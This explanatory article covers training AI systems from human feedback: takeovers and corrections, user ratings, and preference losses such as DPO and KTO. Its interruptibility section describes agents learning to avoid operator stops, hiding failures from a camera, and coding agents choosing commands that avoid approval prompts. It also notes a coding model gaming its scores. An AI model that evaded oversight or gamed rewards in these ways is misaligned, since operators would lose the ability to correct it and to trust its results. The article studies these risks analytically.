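In one test with a small wheeled robot, TAMER unlearned a behaviour because the trainer praised it. The trainer used many quick rewards to teach the robot to stay still when it saw a ball, then taught it to drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. With both objects in view, the robot correctly stayed still. The trainer rewarded this once, and the robot drove forward. For example, TAMER might have predicted a response of 10 for staying and 4 for driving. A response of 1 is positive but far below 10, so it lowers the prediction for staying, and if the prediction falls below 4, the robot drives. Under COACH, any reward for staying makes staying more likely.

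COACH also lets the trainer choose how far back a response applies. The robot chose an action every 0.033 seconds, and older actions received less credit. That credit halved about every half-second for ordinary responses but only about every four minutes for a special strong reward, so the trainer could reinforce a whole sequence of actions.

The robot learned five behaviours with COACH, each in under two minutes, but the trainer was one of the researchers and deliberately used the teaching strategies COACH was designed for. The virtual dog experiment is better evidence of how ordinary people give feedback.

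If operators and end users also judge a system against its recent behaviour, saved ratings become outdated. A thumbs-up for one version may mean only that the answer was better than usual at the time, and the same answer from a later version might get a thumbs-down. The approval rate could also fall because people's expectations have risen, even if the system is no worse.

### The dispute over feedback in conversations

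Chatbot users often give feedback without being asked, for instance by rephrasing a request or pointing out that a chart has no axis label. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied such feedback in two public collections of conversations. More than half of users' later messages in long conversations contained feedback. Most of it was negative, and the rare praise could be misleading, because some users praised a model for complying with a harmful request.

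One test of whether complaints were useful had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, write two new answers to each request that had led to a complaint, one using the complaint and one from the request alone. A reward model, a network trained to predict which answers people prefer, then compared the two. The answer written with the complaint won only 48% of the time when the reward model was given the complaint, and 19% when it wasn't.

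Liu and colleagues also trained two small models on these answers. On a test of short questions, the models scored higher when trained on the answers that used complaints than when trained on the others in three of four comparisons, and about the same in the fourth. On a test of longer, more detailed requests, they scored lower in all four. One of the models scored lower on that test than it had before any training.

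Some of the noise came from the software that looked for feedback. When it labelled every message in a conversation, only 61% of the messages it marked as feedback were correct, and it found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback. The researchers also assumed that each remark referred to the latest answer, though they acknowledge that users sometimes mean an earlier one.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that the feedback was useful and that the evaluation failed to show its value. In 1,000 examples from real conversations, a large model's revisions resolved the user's complaint 89% of the time when the model received the complaint and 70% when it didn't. For a small model, the figures were 53% and 26%. The researchers then selected the cases in which only the revision that used the feedback had resolved the complaint, and asked an AI judge which revision was better. The judge chose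 the revision that used the feedback in only 34% of the large model's cases and 54% of the small model's. In the rest, it chose the other revision or called a tie.

The AI judge may have missed these improvements because it had the same blind spots as the model that wrote the answers. In a test with planted errors, the large model judged pairs of answers written by the small one. It picked the corrected answer 88% of the time when it could fix the error without feedback, but 72% of the time when it could not. The judge also tended to favour stylistic changes, while revisions made with feedback changed the substance more and the style less.

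The figures for real conversations are less reliable than those for planted errors. Another AI model decided whether each complaint had been resolved, and it agreed well with a human annotator on planted errors (a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect) but poorly on real conversations (0.24). So some of the "unresolved" answers that the judge preferred may have been fine. The comparison also favours the revisions that used feedback, because it tested whether an answer addressed a complaint that only one of the two revisions was based on. Even on the planted errors, the judge failed to choose the large model's corrected answer in 45% of the cases where only one answer was correct.

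The two studies also tested different things. Don-Yehiya and colleagues showed that a complaint helps a model repair the answer that caused it. They didn't train a model on the complaints, although they expect the benefit to carry over to training. Liu and colleagues did train models and got mixed results, but they used an AI judge to score the models.

A complaint can help a model fix one answer but teach it the wrong general lesson. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, the model should revise the recipe. But a model trained to give the vegan recipe in response to the original request would give it to everyone who asked for pasta. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to identify complaints that should apply to all users who ask the same question, and only 47.9% passed. A human reviewer agreed with 86% of the model's decisions in a sample. Liu and colleagues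 did not filter complaints this way, which may help explain why their models did worse on detailed requests. Researchers could settle the dispute by training models on filtered complaints and testing them on tasks where people or computer programs can check the answers.

### Feedback that never arrives

A system can learn from people's responses only if it does something they can respond to. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes assistants that repeatedly decide whether to stay silent, ask a question, offer help or act. Users can accept, reject, ignore, correct or undo what the assistant does. If it stays silent, they have no offer to accept or reject, so it doesn't learn whether they wanted help.

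Suppose a programmer would welcome help at 300 of 1,000 moments. An assistant offers help 200 times, and the programmer accepts 160 of the offers. The acceptance rate is 80%, but the log doesn't record the 140 moments when the programmer wanted help and didn't get it. If the developers train the assistant to avoid rejections, it may make only 150 offers, of which the programmer accepts 135. The acceptance rate rises to 90%, but the number of missed moments rises to 165.

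The original assistant could estimate how many moments it misses by offering help at a random sample of the 800 moments when it would normally stay silent. If it made 40 such offers, the programmer would accept about 7, which suggests a total of about 140 missed moments. The other 33 offers would be needless interruptions, and such a small sample gives only a rough estimate. The same approach is too dangerous for approval prompts. Nobody finds out whether a refused command would have been safe, but running refused commands at random would defeat the purpose of asking.

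Ratings also come from only some users. Suppose a product has 1,000 expert users, 20% of whom rate it, and 9,000 beginners, 1% of whom do. If the company uses these ratings to compare two versions of the product, it will have 200 from experts and 90 from beginners.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Experts who like it | 80% | 60% |
| Beginners who like it | 50% | 70% |
| All users who like it | 53% | 69% |
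| Share of ratings that are positive | 71% | 63% |

Most users prefer version B, but version A gets better ratings. Collecting ten times as many ratings in the same way would only make the company more confident in the wrong choice.

The company could correct for this by giving each beginner's rating 20 times the weight of an expert's, because experts are 20 times as likely to rate. But it would have to know which users are beginners. The correction also works only if beginners who rate the product have the same opinions as those who don't, which would be false if beginners mostly rated it when they were annoyed.

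### Disagreement among operators

Two operators can give conflicting feedback even when both are right. If a robot has to push a block around an obstacle, one operator may steer it left and the other right. A simple policy that learns from both may average their actions and push the block straight into the obstacle.

*IIFL* (Datta, Hoque and colleagues, 2023) created this situation with four robot arms and two human supervisors. When both routes were equally short, one supervisor always pushed the block clockwise and the other counterclockwise. The network scores every possible action, so left and right can both score well while straight ahead scores badly. In runs of 150 timesteps, the robots reached the goal an average of 36 times with this method and 7 times with a comparable method that outputs one action. With the scoring method, they still needed 37 resets after collisions, and choosing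 an action took 82 times as much computation.

The method assumes that every supervisor is at least nearly optimal, so it can preserve two good routes but can't detect when one operator is wrong. It also can't settle a conflict over goals. If one operator wants a delivery robot to hurry and another wants it to keep well away from pedestrians, someone has to decide which matters more.

Feedback can also be too narrow if it comes from a single source. In the Pac-Man study, Cederborg and colleagues included a simulated teacher that knew one winning strategy and criticised moves that departed from it. The agent scored higher with labels from people than with labels from the simulated teacher, by 462 to 444 on one board and 413 to 372 on the other. The researchers suggest that people approved of several good strategies, so they didn't discourage the agent from exploring them.

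### Judging whether feedback helped

People who correct a system may assume that their corrections improved it. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) tested this in *Assessing Policy Updates* with 280 people and a simulated agent that collected coloured balls while avoiding lava. In each of five rounds, participants corrected the agent's moves, and the software switched to whichever of several ready-made policies agreed best with their corrections. Most participants then saw the old and new versions side by side and chose which to keep.

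In a group that received every update automatically, the new version did better in 74% of comparisons on the board where people had given feedback. Averaged over 18 boards, it did better in only 65%.

The researchers warned participants that updates could make the agent worse. Even so, when an update had not improved the agent overall, participants who saw both versions on the board they had just corrected chose correctly only 42.0% of the time. With a board that showed the largest difference in score between the versions, 72.7% of choices were correct. Yet participants rated the familiar board higher for showing how their feedback had changed the agent.

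A developer who reruns the task they complained about is in much the same position as the participants who saw the familiar board. The rerun shows whether the agent fixed that problem, but not whether it got worse at other tasks. The researchers used an exact scoring rule to find the more revealing boards, so tests like them are hard to create in practice. Without such a rule, developers could look for tasks on which the old and new versions behave differently and ask people to compare the results.

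## Training on operators' takeovers and corrections

Takeovers record situations that the robot handled badly. Ordinary demonstrations contain few of these, which is the main reason to train on takeovers.

### Why copying demonstrations fails over long tasks

The simplest form of imitation learning, behavioural cloning, trains a policy on a fixed set of demonstrations. Skilled demonstrators rarely make mistakes, so their demonstrations rarely show how to recover from one. A robot that strays slightly from the demonstrated path ends up in an unfamiliar situation, where it is more likely to make another mistake and stray further.

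Suppose a policy makes a mistake on 0.1% of steps while on the demonstrated path, but gets every step wrong after its first mistake. It averages about 5 wrong steps in a task of 100 steps and about 19 in a task of 200, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the errors. If it could recover from each mistake immediately, the averages would be 0.1 and 0.2.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

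1. Train a policy on an expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the policy act and record the situations it reaches. In early rounds, the expert may control some of the steps.
3. Have the expert label each situation with the action they would have taken.
4. Add these labels to all the earlier data, train a new policy, and return to step 2.

The expert labels the situations that the learner's mistakes lead to, so the training data include recoveries. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes the expert's job as deciding whether they agree with the learner's action and, if not, what the learner should have done.

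The theory compares worst cases. Let J be a policy's expected total cost over a task of T steps, where each step costs between 0 and 1. Then

behavioural cloning: J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

DAgger: J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + uTε′ + a constant.

Here ε is how often the cloned policy disagrees with the expert in situations the expert reached. The DAgger error, ε′, is the error rate of the best single policy, chosen with hindsight, on all the situations collected over the rounds. The factor u is the most one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert acts perfectly from then on.

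The DAgger bound applies to the best policy from a series of rounds, and the number of rounds needed grows roughly in proportion to uT. It assumes that the expert can label any situation and that each round collects enough data. The expert's share of control in step 2, averaged over the rounds, must approach zero. The training method must also be "no-regret," meaning that its average error over the rounds approaches that of the best fixed policy. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) notes that a no-regret method doesn't have to retrain on all the old data, since methods such as gradient descent can learn from each new batch.

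The linear bound isn't always better. If a robot drops a glass and the rest of the task becomes impossible, u can be as large as T, which makes the bound quadratic again. ε′ may also be much larger than ε, because a clumsy learner gets into a wider range of situations than an expert.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games. The labels came from a person for a racing game and from a near-optimal planning program for Super Mario Bros. Unlike an operator, a program can label every situation without getting tired or distracted.

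### When a person takes over only sometimes

Labelling actions for DAgger is awkward in a moving car, because the person turns the steering wheel to show what they would do while the learner may be steering. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argue in *HG-DAgger* that this is less safe and probably makes the labels worse, because the car seems to respond late to the wheel. In their human-gated version, the person watches and takes full control when necessary, and the learner is trained on what they do while in control. It drove better than learners trained with DAgger or behavioural cloning, both in simulation and in a real car.

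The DAgger bound doesn't apply to HG-DAgger, because an operator who misses a mistake provides no label for it. DAgger's expert labels every situation the learner reaches, including ones where the learner's mistake is easy to miss.

Developers must also decide what to do with the actions the robot took on its own. HG-DAgger leaves them out. Liu and colleagues, who studied the coffee-packing robot arm, used most of them but gave them less weight. They sorted the recorded steps into demonstrations, interventions, the 15 robot actions before each intervention, and all other robot actions. Their operator took about two seconds, or about 15 robot actions, to react, so they assumed the robot was already going wrong during those actions.

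Each group's training weight is its target share of the data divided by its actual share. Suppose 10,000 recorded steps include 2,000 from demonstrations, 1,000 from interventions, 300 from just before interventions, and 6,700 other robot actions. Liu and colleagues' rules raise interventions from 10% to 50% of the data, so each intervention step gets a weight of 5. Demonstrations keep their 20% share and get a weight of 1. The steps just before interventions get a weight of 0. The other robot actions fall from 67% to 30%, so their weight is about 0.45.

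In their simulations, policies performed best when interventions made up half of the weighted data, and performed worse when any group of data lost its special weight. Interventions were also the most useful data to keep. When there was room for only 500 recorded runs, discarding those with the fewest interventions worked at least as well as keeping every run, and training took half as long.

A later comparison favoured leaving out the robot's actions. In *I3L*, Ai, Luey and colleagues (2026) tested several training methods on two simulated tasks. Each method used 100 runs with corrections, collected in four rounds.

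| Training data | Fridge and radio task | Strawberry task |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations and corrections only (HG-DAgger) | 90.0% | 92.8% |
| Weighted as Liu and colleagues proposed | 71.6% | 78.8% |
| Everything, unweighted | 88.0% | 10.8% |

These success rates come from one trained policy per method and task, tested under five sets of starting conditions, so they don't show how much the results would vary if the researchers retrained each policy. That variation may be large, since the weighted method's success rate on the strawberry task went from 78.8% after the second round to 37.6% after the third and back to 78.8% after the fourth. A person decided when to intervene in these tests, but a program with full knowledge of the simulation made the corrections, probably more consistently than a person would have. The very poor result from unweighted data is still a strong warning against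 copying whatever a deployed robot does.

### The takeover as a penalty

All these methods copy what the operator did, whereas *RLIF* (2023) learns from the decision to intervene. It gives a reward of −1 to the action that triggers a takeover and 0 to every other action, then uses reinforcement learning to find a policy that triggers few takeovers. The penalty also lowers the value of earlier actions that lead to a takeover. With a discount of 0.9 per step, an action that always leads to a takeover three steps later has a value of about −0.73.

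This method needs neither an operator who can do the task well nor a separate measure of success. Someone who recognises that a robot is about to drop a plate can provide a useful penalty even if their own attempt to save the plate fails. But the method depends heavily on why the operator did or didn't intervene. If they took over because they were in a hurry, the policy learns to avoid harmless actions, and if they missed a serious mistake because they weren't looking, the mistake counts as acceptable.

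The RLIF paper also acknowledges that the robot has to keep acting in the real world while it learns. A safety driver or other supervisor reduces the risk, but ordinary imitation learning can avoid this stage, which is one of its attractions.

### Corrections compared with more demonstrations

Ai and colleagues provide the best evidence that corrections help more than additional demonstrations. They tested eight tasks, two simulated and six on real robots, ranging from hanging up a mug to preparing breakfast bowls. For each task, they started with a policy trained on 75 or 100 demonstrations and added either 100 more demonstrations or 100 runs in which an operator corrected the robot.

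The starting policies succeeded 25.6% of the time on average. More demonstrations raised this to 58.3%, and corrections raised it to 93.9%. Only the corrected parts of the second set went into training, so the advantage of corrections did not come from more data. Each real-robot result comes from 25 attempts, which is enough to establish a difference of this size on average but not to rank policies that succeeded 23 and 24 times.

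The controls for the real robots included one or two small jointed arms. These moved along with the robot's own arms while it worked by itself, so they already matched its position when a takeover began. An operator took over by touching a grip and gave control back by letting go. Part of the success may be due to this equipment, since the study didn't compare it with a simpler controller.

Collecting the corrections in rounds seems to help. In the simulated tasks, updating the policy after every 25 runs led to final success rates of 90.0% and 92.8%, compared with 80.0% and 89.2% when all 100 corrections were for the original policy. An updated policy makes different mistakes, which the operator can then correct.

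Software may be able to do much of the correcting. In Zhang, Tang and colleagues' *Easy-IIL* (2026), a person demonstrates a task once, and software adapts that demonstration to new object positions. The software provides most of the later demonstrations and takes over from the learner at random moments, while the person steps in only to prevent a failure. This cut the person's hands-on work by a factor of 9 to 10 with about the same final performance, though the person still had to watch.

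### Corrections mixed with the robots' own trials

In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a single policy on 16 two-armed robots that restocked groceries, made tea, juice and cocktails, and packed shoes. Operators took over when they thought a robot needed correction. Reinforcement learning then updated the policy using both the operators' actions and the robots' own successes and failures.

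| Training | Four grocery tasks | Four long tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| HG-DAgger | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| New method, before deployment | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| New method, after deployment | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

The main result is an average success rate of 95%, but only the grocery scores count completed tasks. In the long tasks, each step earned 1 point for a clean success, half a point for a small flaw or a single retry, and 0 for failure. A run that fails one of its eight steps can score 0.875 without finishing the task.

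Wang and colleagues don't report what share of the deployment data came from operators, and they did not test a version trained without the interventions, so it is unknown how much the interventions contributed to the improvement. Of the 19-point improvement over demonstrations alone, 12 points came before deployment, when the policy learned from 652.5 hours of stored data. This data included earlier robot runs and 188 hours in which people deliberately explored failures. Interventions can account for at most the remaining 7 points or so, which also include the effect of autonomous trials during deployment.

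The comparison with HG-DAgger can't show how much the interventions contributed either. HG-DAgger gained 9 points from a similar amount of deployment, about 60 robot-hours, but it started from the weaker policy, which had more mistakes left to fix, and it didn't use the stored failures. To measure the interventions' contribution, researchers would need to start from the same policy and compare equal hours of deployment with interventions, without them, and with interventions that stop a run but aren't used for training.

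### Learning without corrective actions

Chao Yu, Shu'ang Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Fleet Experience*, kept data from human corrections separate from data the robots gathered by practising on their own. They trained policies for five tasks, such as folding a T-shirt and packing a phone into its box. Policies trained on demonstrations succeeded 36.3% of the time on average, and HG-DAgger with human corrections raised this to 81.0%. The robots then practised without corrections, and the average rose to 97.3%. Each figure comes from 120 attempts per task on two robots that had not contributed training data.

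In the final stage, the policy copied only successful runs, but failures determined which parts of those runs it trained on most. When a run failed, the software took up to three seconds of recording from shortly before the end, searched the successful runs for similar moments, and trained the policy more often on what the robots had done in them. On the phone-packing task with 16 robots, this method reached 86.7%, compared with 64.2% when the software chose moments from successful runs at random.

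Corrections produced 45 of the 61 points gained, but they came first, when there were many easy mistakes to fix. Autonomous practice then removed 86% of the remaining failures. The study doesn't show that practice could have replaced corrections from the beginning, and a policy that rarely succeeds would have few good runs to copy. Even after the corrections, practice with only eight robots made the policies worse on two tasks. On phone packing, practice with 96 robots raised success from 79.2% to 98.3%.

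It is also unclear whether further corrections would have done as well. As the fleet grew, HG-DAgger stopped improving on two tasks and got worse on a third, perhaps because the operators could not keep up with so many robots. The operators' own skill may also have limited the policies. When people controlled the robots throughout, they succeeded only about 81% of the time on average, almost the same as the HG-DAgger policies. The similar averages may be a coincidence, since the results differed on individual tasks, but a policy that copies people will also copy some of their failures. Copying only successful runs avoids part of this problem.

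Training without corrective actions still requires people. In the 96-robot session, which lasted about seven hours excluding lunch, the fleet completed 9,834 runs. Operators judged whether each run had succeeded, reset the objects, and watched for danger. This work takes less skill than steering a robot arm, but the amount of it still grows with the number of robots.

### What a falling takeover rate means

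Researchers often use a falling number of takeovers as evidence that a robot needs less help. In Ai and colleagues' eight tasks, the time operators spent in control per run fell by 72% over four rounds. But an operator who pays less attention also takes over less often. Suppose a robot makes 200 serious errors in 1,000 runs and its operator catches 90% of them. Either of the following changes would halve the number of takeovers.

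| | At first | Better policy | Less attentive operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious errors | 200 | 100 | 200 |
| Share caught | 90% | 90% | 45% |
| Takeovers | 180 | 90 | 90 |
| Errors missed | 20 | 10 | 110 |

Takeovers can also become less frequent for a harmless reason. Operators may learn which wobbles a robot can correct by itself and stop stepping in for those.

In the eight-task study, a better policy explains most of the change, because the final policies succeeded 93.9% of the time without help. Liu and colleagues' results are also reassuring. The operator and robot together completed every task while interventions fell, and an inattentive operator would probably have let some runs fail.

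Ai and colleagues' separate study of three operators with different amounts of experience is harder to interpret. Each operator supervised 75 attempts to hang up a mug, in three rounds. The share of time they spent in control, counted from the start of the study, fell from 16.1% to 11.8% for one operator, 34.6% to 19.9% for another, and 16.4% to 14.7% for the third.

These running totals understate the change. If all rounds were equally long, the three operators' shares averaged about 9.7%, 12.6% and 13.9% over the last two rounds. The operator who intervened most at first ended up close to the others. This could mean that the policy had improved greatly or that the operator had become more tolerant. The study reports only takeovers for these operators, not how well the policies trained on their corrections performed without help.

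Several kinds of data could separate these explanations:

- **Tests without help.** Each version of the policy attempts the same set of starting positions with nobody intervening except to prevent damage. This measures the policy directly.
- **The old policy again.** Without announcing it, researchers mix some runs of the first policy into the last round. If operators take over from it as often as they did at first, their attention and standards have probably not changed.
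- **A second reviewer.** Someone else examines a random sample of runs that had no takeover and counts the errors the operator missed.
- **Reaction times.** A growing delay between the start of an error and the takeover suggests lower attention or greater tolerance, though not which of the two.

Takeover time also leaves out most of the operator's work. The four household tasks in Ai and colleagues' study averaged about 83 seconds. An operator who steps in for five seconds still has to watch during the other 78, and the researchers did not measure this supervision.

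Errors that the operator misses also affect later training. HG-DAgger only lacks a correction for them, but a method that trains on the actions the robot takes on its own may copy them, and RLIF treats them as good behaviour. A tired operator can therefore make the next policy worse even though the takeover rate appears to improve.

### How interruptions can distort learning

A learner that receives rewards can also learn to avoid its operator. Suppose a delivery robot earns 10 points for a trip through a corridor and 7 for a longer route. For safety, an operator stops the robot on half of the corridor trips, and it earns nothing for those. A corridor trip is then worth only 5 points on average, so a robot that learns from this average will take the longer route. The interruptions have taught it to avoid the corridor, although nobody intended that.

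Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, studied which learners have this problem. In their setting, an interruption temporarily replaces the agent's choice of action. Two standard methods respond differently because they estimate the future in different ways. After an action that earns reward r and leads to state s′, they move their estimate of the action's value towards

Q-learning: r + γ × (the value of the best action in s′)

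Sarsa: r + γ × (the value of the action actually taken in s′),

where γ is the discount on future rewards.

Sarsa includes the operator's forced stop in its estimate, so it values entering the corridor at 5 points and learns to avoid it. Q-learning bases its estimate on the best available action, which is to continue, so it values entering the corridor at 10 points and keeps using it. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is already safely interruptible in this sense and that a small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too. The modified Sarsa calculates its estimate with an action from the agent's own policy instead of the one the operator forced.

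MIRI's *New paper: "Safely interruptible agents"* (2016) described the paper as a new approach to corrigibility, the wider problem of building agents that don't resist correction. Press reports called the work a "big red button" for AI. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out that adding a stop button is easy, and that the hard part is training an agent that doesn't learn to prevent people from using it.

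The result for Q-learning has important conditions. The agent has to keep trying every action in every situation, so the operator can't interrupt it every time. A robot that never gets through the corridor can't learn that the trip is worth 10 points. The guarantee also covers only what the agent eventually learns, and interruptions can still influence it before then. *(Non-)Interruptibility of Sarsa(λ) and Q-Learning* points this out, though its author has since marked the notebook as outdated. Finally, the proof covers small problems in which the agent can store a separate value for each situation and action, not the large neural networks that control today's robots.

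The training data must also record that the interruption replaced the robot's action. If the log shows only that the robot entered the corridor and then switched off, the shutdown looks like a feature of the corridor, and Q-learning will also learn to avoid the corridor.

RLIF breaks another condition by design, because it penalizes the learner when an operator takes over. This works if doing the task well is the only way to prevent takeovers. But if a robot could also prevent them by keeping a slipping grip out of the camera's view, the penalty would encourage that just as much.

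Helpful interruptions can cause the opposite problem, where an agent learns to seek them. Orseau and Armstrong's definition of safe interruptibility also rules this out. Suppose a robot that grips cups loosely would succeed in 20% of runs on its own, but an operator rescues it so often that 90% succeed. If training scores each run only by how it ended, the loose grip will score well because the rescued runs count as successes.

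Wang and colleagues use this kind of score, giving a successful run the same reward whether or not an operator helped. The high value for a loose grip is therefore too high unless the policy can learn to perform the rescue itself. They also found that estimates based on long stretches of a run worked less well during deployment, and suggest this may be because those stretches mixed the robot's actions with the operator's.

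Coding agents could develop the same problem through approval prompts. Suppose a developer rewarded an agent for finishing tasks and counted every session that ended with the user refusing a command as a failure. A refusal would then lower the score of the actions that led to the prompt, even if the user refused only because they were about to leave. The agent could raise its score by proposing safer commands, but also by finding commands that don't trigger a prompt.

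## Updating a live model from ratings and user behaviour

An operator who takes over from a robot shows it a better action. Users of chatbots and code editors usually give much less information, such as a click, a complaint or an edit that they later delete. But they produce an enormous number of these signals, and developers can use them to retrain a model already in service.

### One update cycle

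Cursor, whose code editor is now called Grok Build, has published the most detailed account of this process. Jackson and colleagues described the cycle for its coding model, Composer, in March 2026:

1. **Log.** The editor records how users respond to the current version. Each cycle gathers billions of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write.
2. **Score.** Software converts the responses into rewards.
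3. **Train.** The training program adjusts all the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.
4. **Test.** The new version attempts a set of standard tasks, including Cursor's own benchmark, so that engineers can see whether it has become worse at anything.
5. **Release.** If the results are good, users get the new version, and their responses to it supply the next cycle's data.

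A full cycle takes about five hours. Standard tasks can't measure whether users are happier, so Cursor also ran A/B tests, which give users different versions at the same time. For Composer 1.5, the share of edits that stayed in the codebase rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response times fell by 10.3%.

The gains are modest, and Cursor doesn't report the starting rates, the number of users or how many updates were needed. Faster responses from the model may also have prevented some complaints. The two behavioural measures closely resemble the user responses that Cursor trains on, so they are better evidence that training improved what it targeted than that the code improved. Composer has also sometimes found ways to avoid bad scores without doing better work.

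### Turning a response into a number

The choice of rewards determines what the model learns to do. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified example from Cursor's autocomplete model. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If a user would accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it earns on average

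0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance has an average reward of 0.15, and one with a 10% chance has an average reward of −0.15. The model learns to show a suggestion only when its chance of acceptance is above 25%. Rewards of 0.5 for acceptance and −0.5 for rejection would raise that threshold to 50%, so the assistant would make fewer suggestions. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the suggestion's size.

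Written reactions are harder to score. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) trained a small model to identify an AI agent's successful attempts from simulated users' reactions. The agent then trained on those attempts overnight. An early version of the small model scored "Thank you so much for trying! I'll look on my own" as full praise. A later version first checks whether the user has given a clear verdict, and discards the reaction if not.

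Reading reactions correctly doesn't help when the user is mistaken. In a customer-service test, the simulated customers could not see whether the agent had really changed their records. The reader interpreted their reactions correctly, but in 80% of the attempts it selected for training, the agent had failed and the customer had thanked it anyway.

### Why the data must be fresh and plentiful

Cursor trains its autocomplete model with a policy gradient, a form of reinforcement learning that uses this rule:

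∇J = E[ R(s, a) × ∇ log π(a | s) ]

Here J is the average reward, s is the situation, a is the action the model took, R(s, a) is the reward for that action, and π(a | s) is the probability the model gave it. ∇ means the change in the weights that would increase a quantity fastest. The rule makes rewarded actions more likely and penalised ones less likely, in proportion to the reward.

E is an average over actions chosen by the model being trained, so the rule needs data from the current version. Suppose a model proposes long rewrites half the time, users reject most of them, and an update reduces the share to 5%. Half the proposals in the old log are still long rewrites. Training on that log again would mostly discourage long rewrites, which are now rare, and the log may have few examples of what the model does instead.

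Developers can correct for this by weighting each old response by the new version's probability of producing it divided by the old version's. A logged long rewrite would get a weight of 0.05 / 0.5, or 0.1. But an action that the old version took 0.1% of the time and the new one takes 20% of the time would get a weight of 200, so a few such responses could dominate the update. Cursor avoids most of this problem by releasing versions quickly. Jackson and colleagues add that training on older data makes it easier to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

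Fresh data is still noisy, because people sometimes reject good edits and keep bad ones. Suppose users keep 80% of edits, and an improvement raises this by a relative 2.28%, to 81.8%. In a comparison of 1,000 edits from each version, chance would typically shift the measured difference by about 1.8 percentage points, as much as the improvement itself. With 100,000 edits from each, the typical shift would fall to about 0.18 points. A training update has to pick up many such small effects at once, and a product with few users can't collect enough responses for this in five hours.

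Composer's users usually respond to an edit within an hour. Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work alone for longer, which would make feedback rarer but clearer, since people would judge a finished result.

### Learning from a choice between two answers

Some products occasionally show two answers and ask which is better. The usual way to turn such choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that each answer y to a request x has a hidden score r(x, y), and that a person prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ with probability

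P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The function σ turns any number into a probability. If the scores are 2 and 1, people choose the first answer 73% of the time. Equal scores give 50%. Only the difference between the scores matters, so scores of 12 and 11 would also give 73%.

A model trained only to raise this score would soon write answers unlike any that people had compared, and for those the learned score may be badly wrong. Developers therefore keep a frozen copy of the model, called the reference model, and penalise the new one for moving away from it. Training maximises

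average r(x, y) − β × KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref).

Here π_θ is the model in training, with weights θ, and π_ref is the reference model. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log[π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] over answers generated by π_θ. It is zero when the two models are identical. The setting β controls the strength of the penalty.

The best model under this rule multiplies the reference model's odds between two answers by exp(score difference / β). Suppose the reference model gives a good answer a probability of 20% and a bad one 40%, and the good answer scores 0.2 higher. With β = 0.1, the odds in favour of the good answer rise from 0.5 to about 3.7. With β = 0.5, they rise to about 0.75, so the bad answer remains more likely.

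Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used this relation to train directly on people's choices, without a separate network to predict scores. Their method, DPO, rearranges the relation so that an answer's score depends on how much more likely the model has become to give it:

r(x, y) = β log[ π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ] + a term that depends only on x.

The last term cancels in the Bradley-Terry model because both answers are to the same request. The loss, the number that training reduces, is then

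L = −log σ( β log[π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log[π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] ),

where y_w is the answer the person chose and y_l is the one they rejected.

For example, suppose a model can give only three answers to a request, A, B and C, with probabilities of 20%, 40% and 40%. A user prefers A to B, and β is 0.1. The model and the reference are initially identical, so both logarithms are zero, σ(0) is 0.5 and the loss is 0.693. A training step (with a step size of 10, far larger than in practice) raises A's raw score by 0.5 and lowers B's by the same amount.

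| Answer | Before | After one DPO update | After one thumbs-up for A (KTO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 34% | 25% |
| B | 40% | 25% | 37% |
| C | 40% | 41% | 37% |

The loss falls to 0.644, and the next step for this pair will be slightly smaller. DPO makes the largest updates on pairs that the model ranks wrongly.

The reference model limits how much a live model can change in each round of training. If developers replace the reference with the newest version every five hours, each version stays close to the one before, but the total change over many rounds has no limit.

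### Learning from single ratings and replies

Most feedback in use concerns one answer, with nothing to compare it to. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, designed a loss for this case, taking its shape from Kahneman and Tversky's research on how people judge gains and losses against a reference point. For each rated answer, let r = log[π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]. The loss is

thumbs-up: λ_D × [1 − σ(β(r − z₀))]

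thumbs-down: λ_U × [1 − σ(β(z₀ − r))].

The reference point z₀ is the KL divergence, which measures how far the model has moved overall from the reference model. A good answer counts as an improvement only if its log-probability has risen by more than z₀. The weights λ_D and λ_U set how much desirable and undesirable examples matter.

The table's last column shows the same model after a thumbs-up for A, with both weights set to 1. A becomes more likely, and B and C become less likely to the same degree, because the rating doesn't indicate which of them is worse.

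The weights matter when ratings are lopsided. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend setting them so that the total weight of the good examples is 1 to 1.5 times that of the bad ones. In a log with 9,700 approvals and 300 refusals, which matches Claude Code's 97% approval rate, each refusal would count 22 to 32 times as much as an approval. This keeps the refusals from having too little effect on the model, but it magnifies mistaken refusals just as much.

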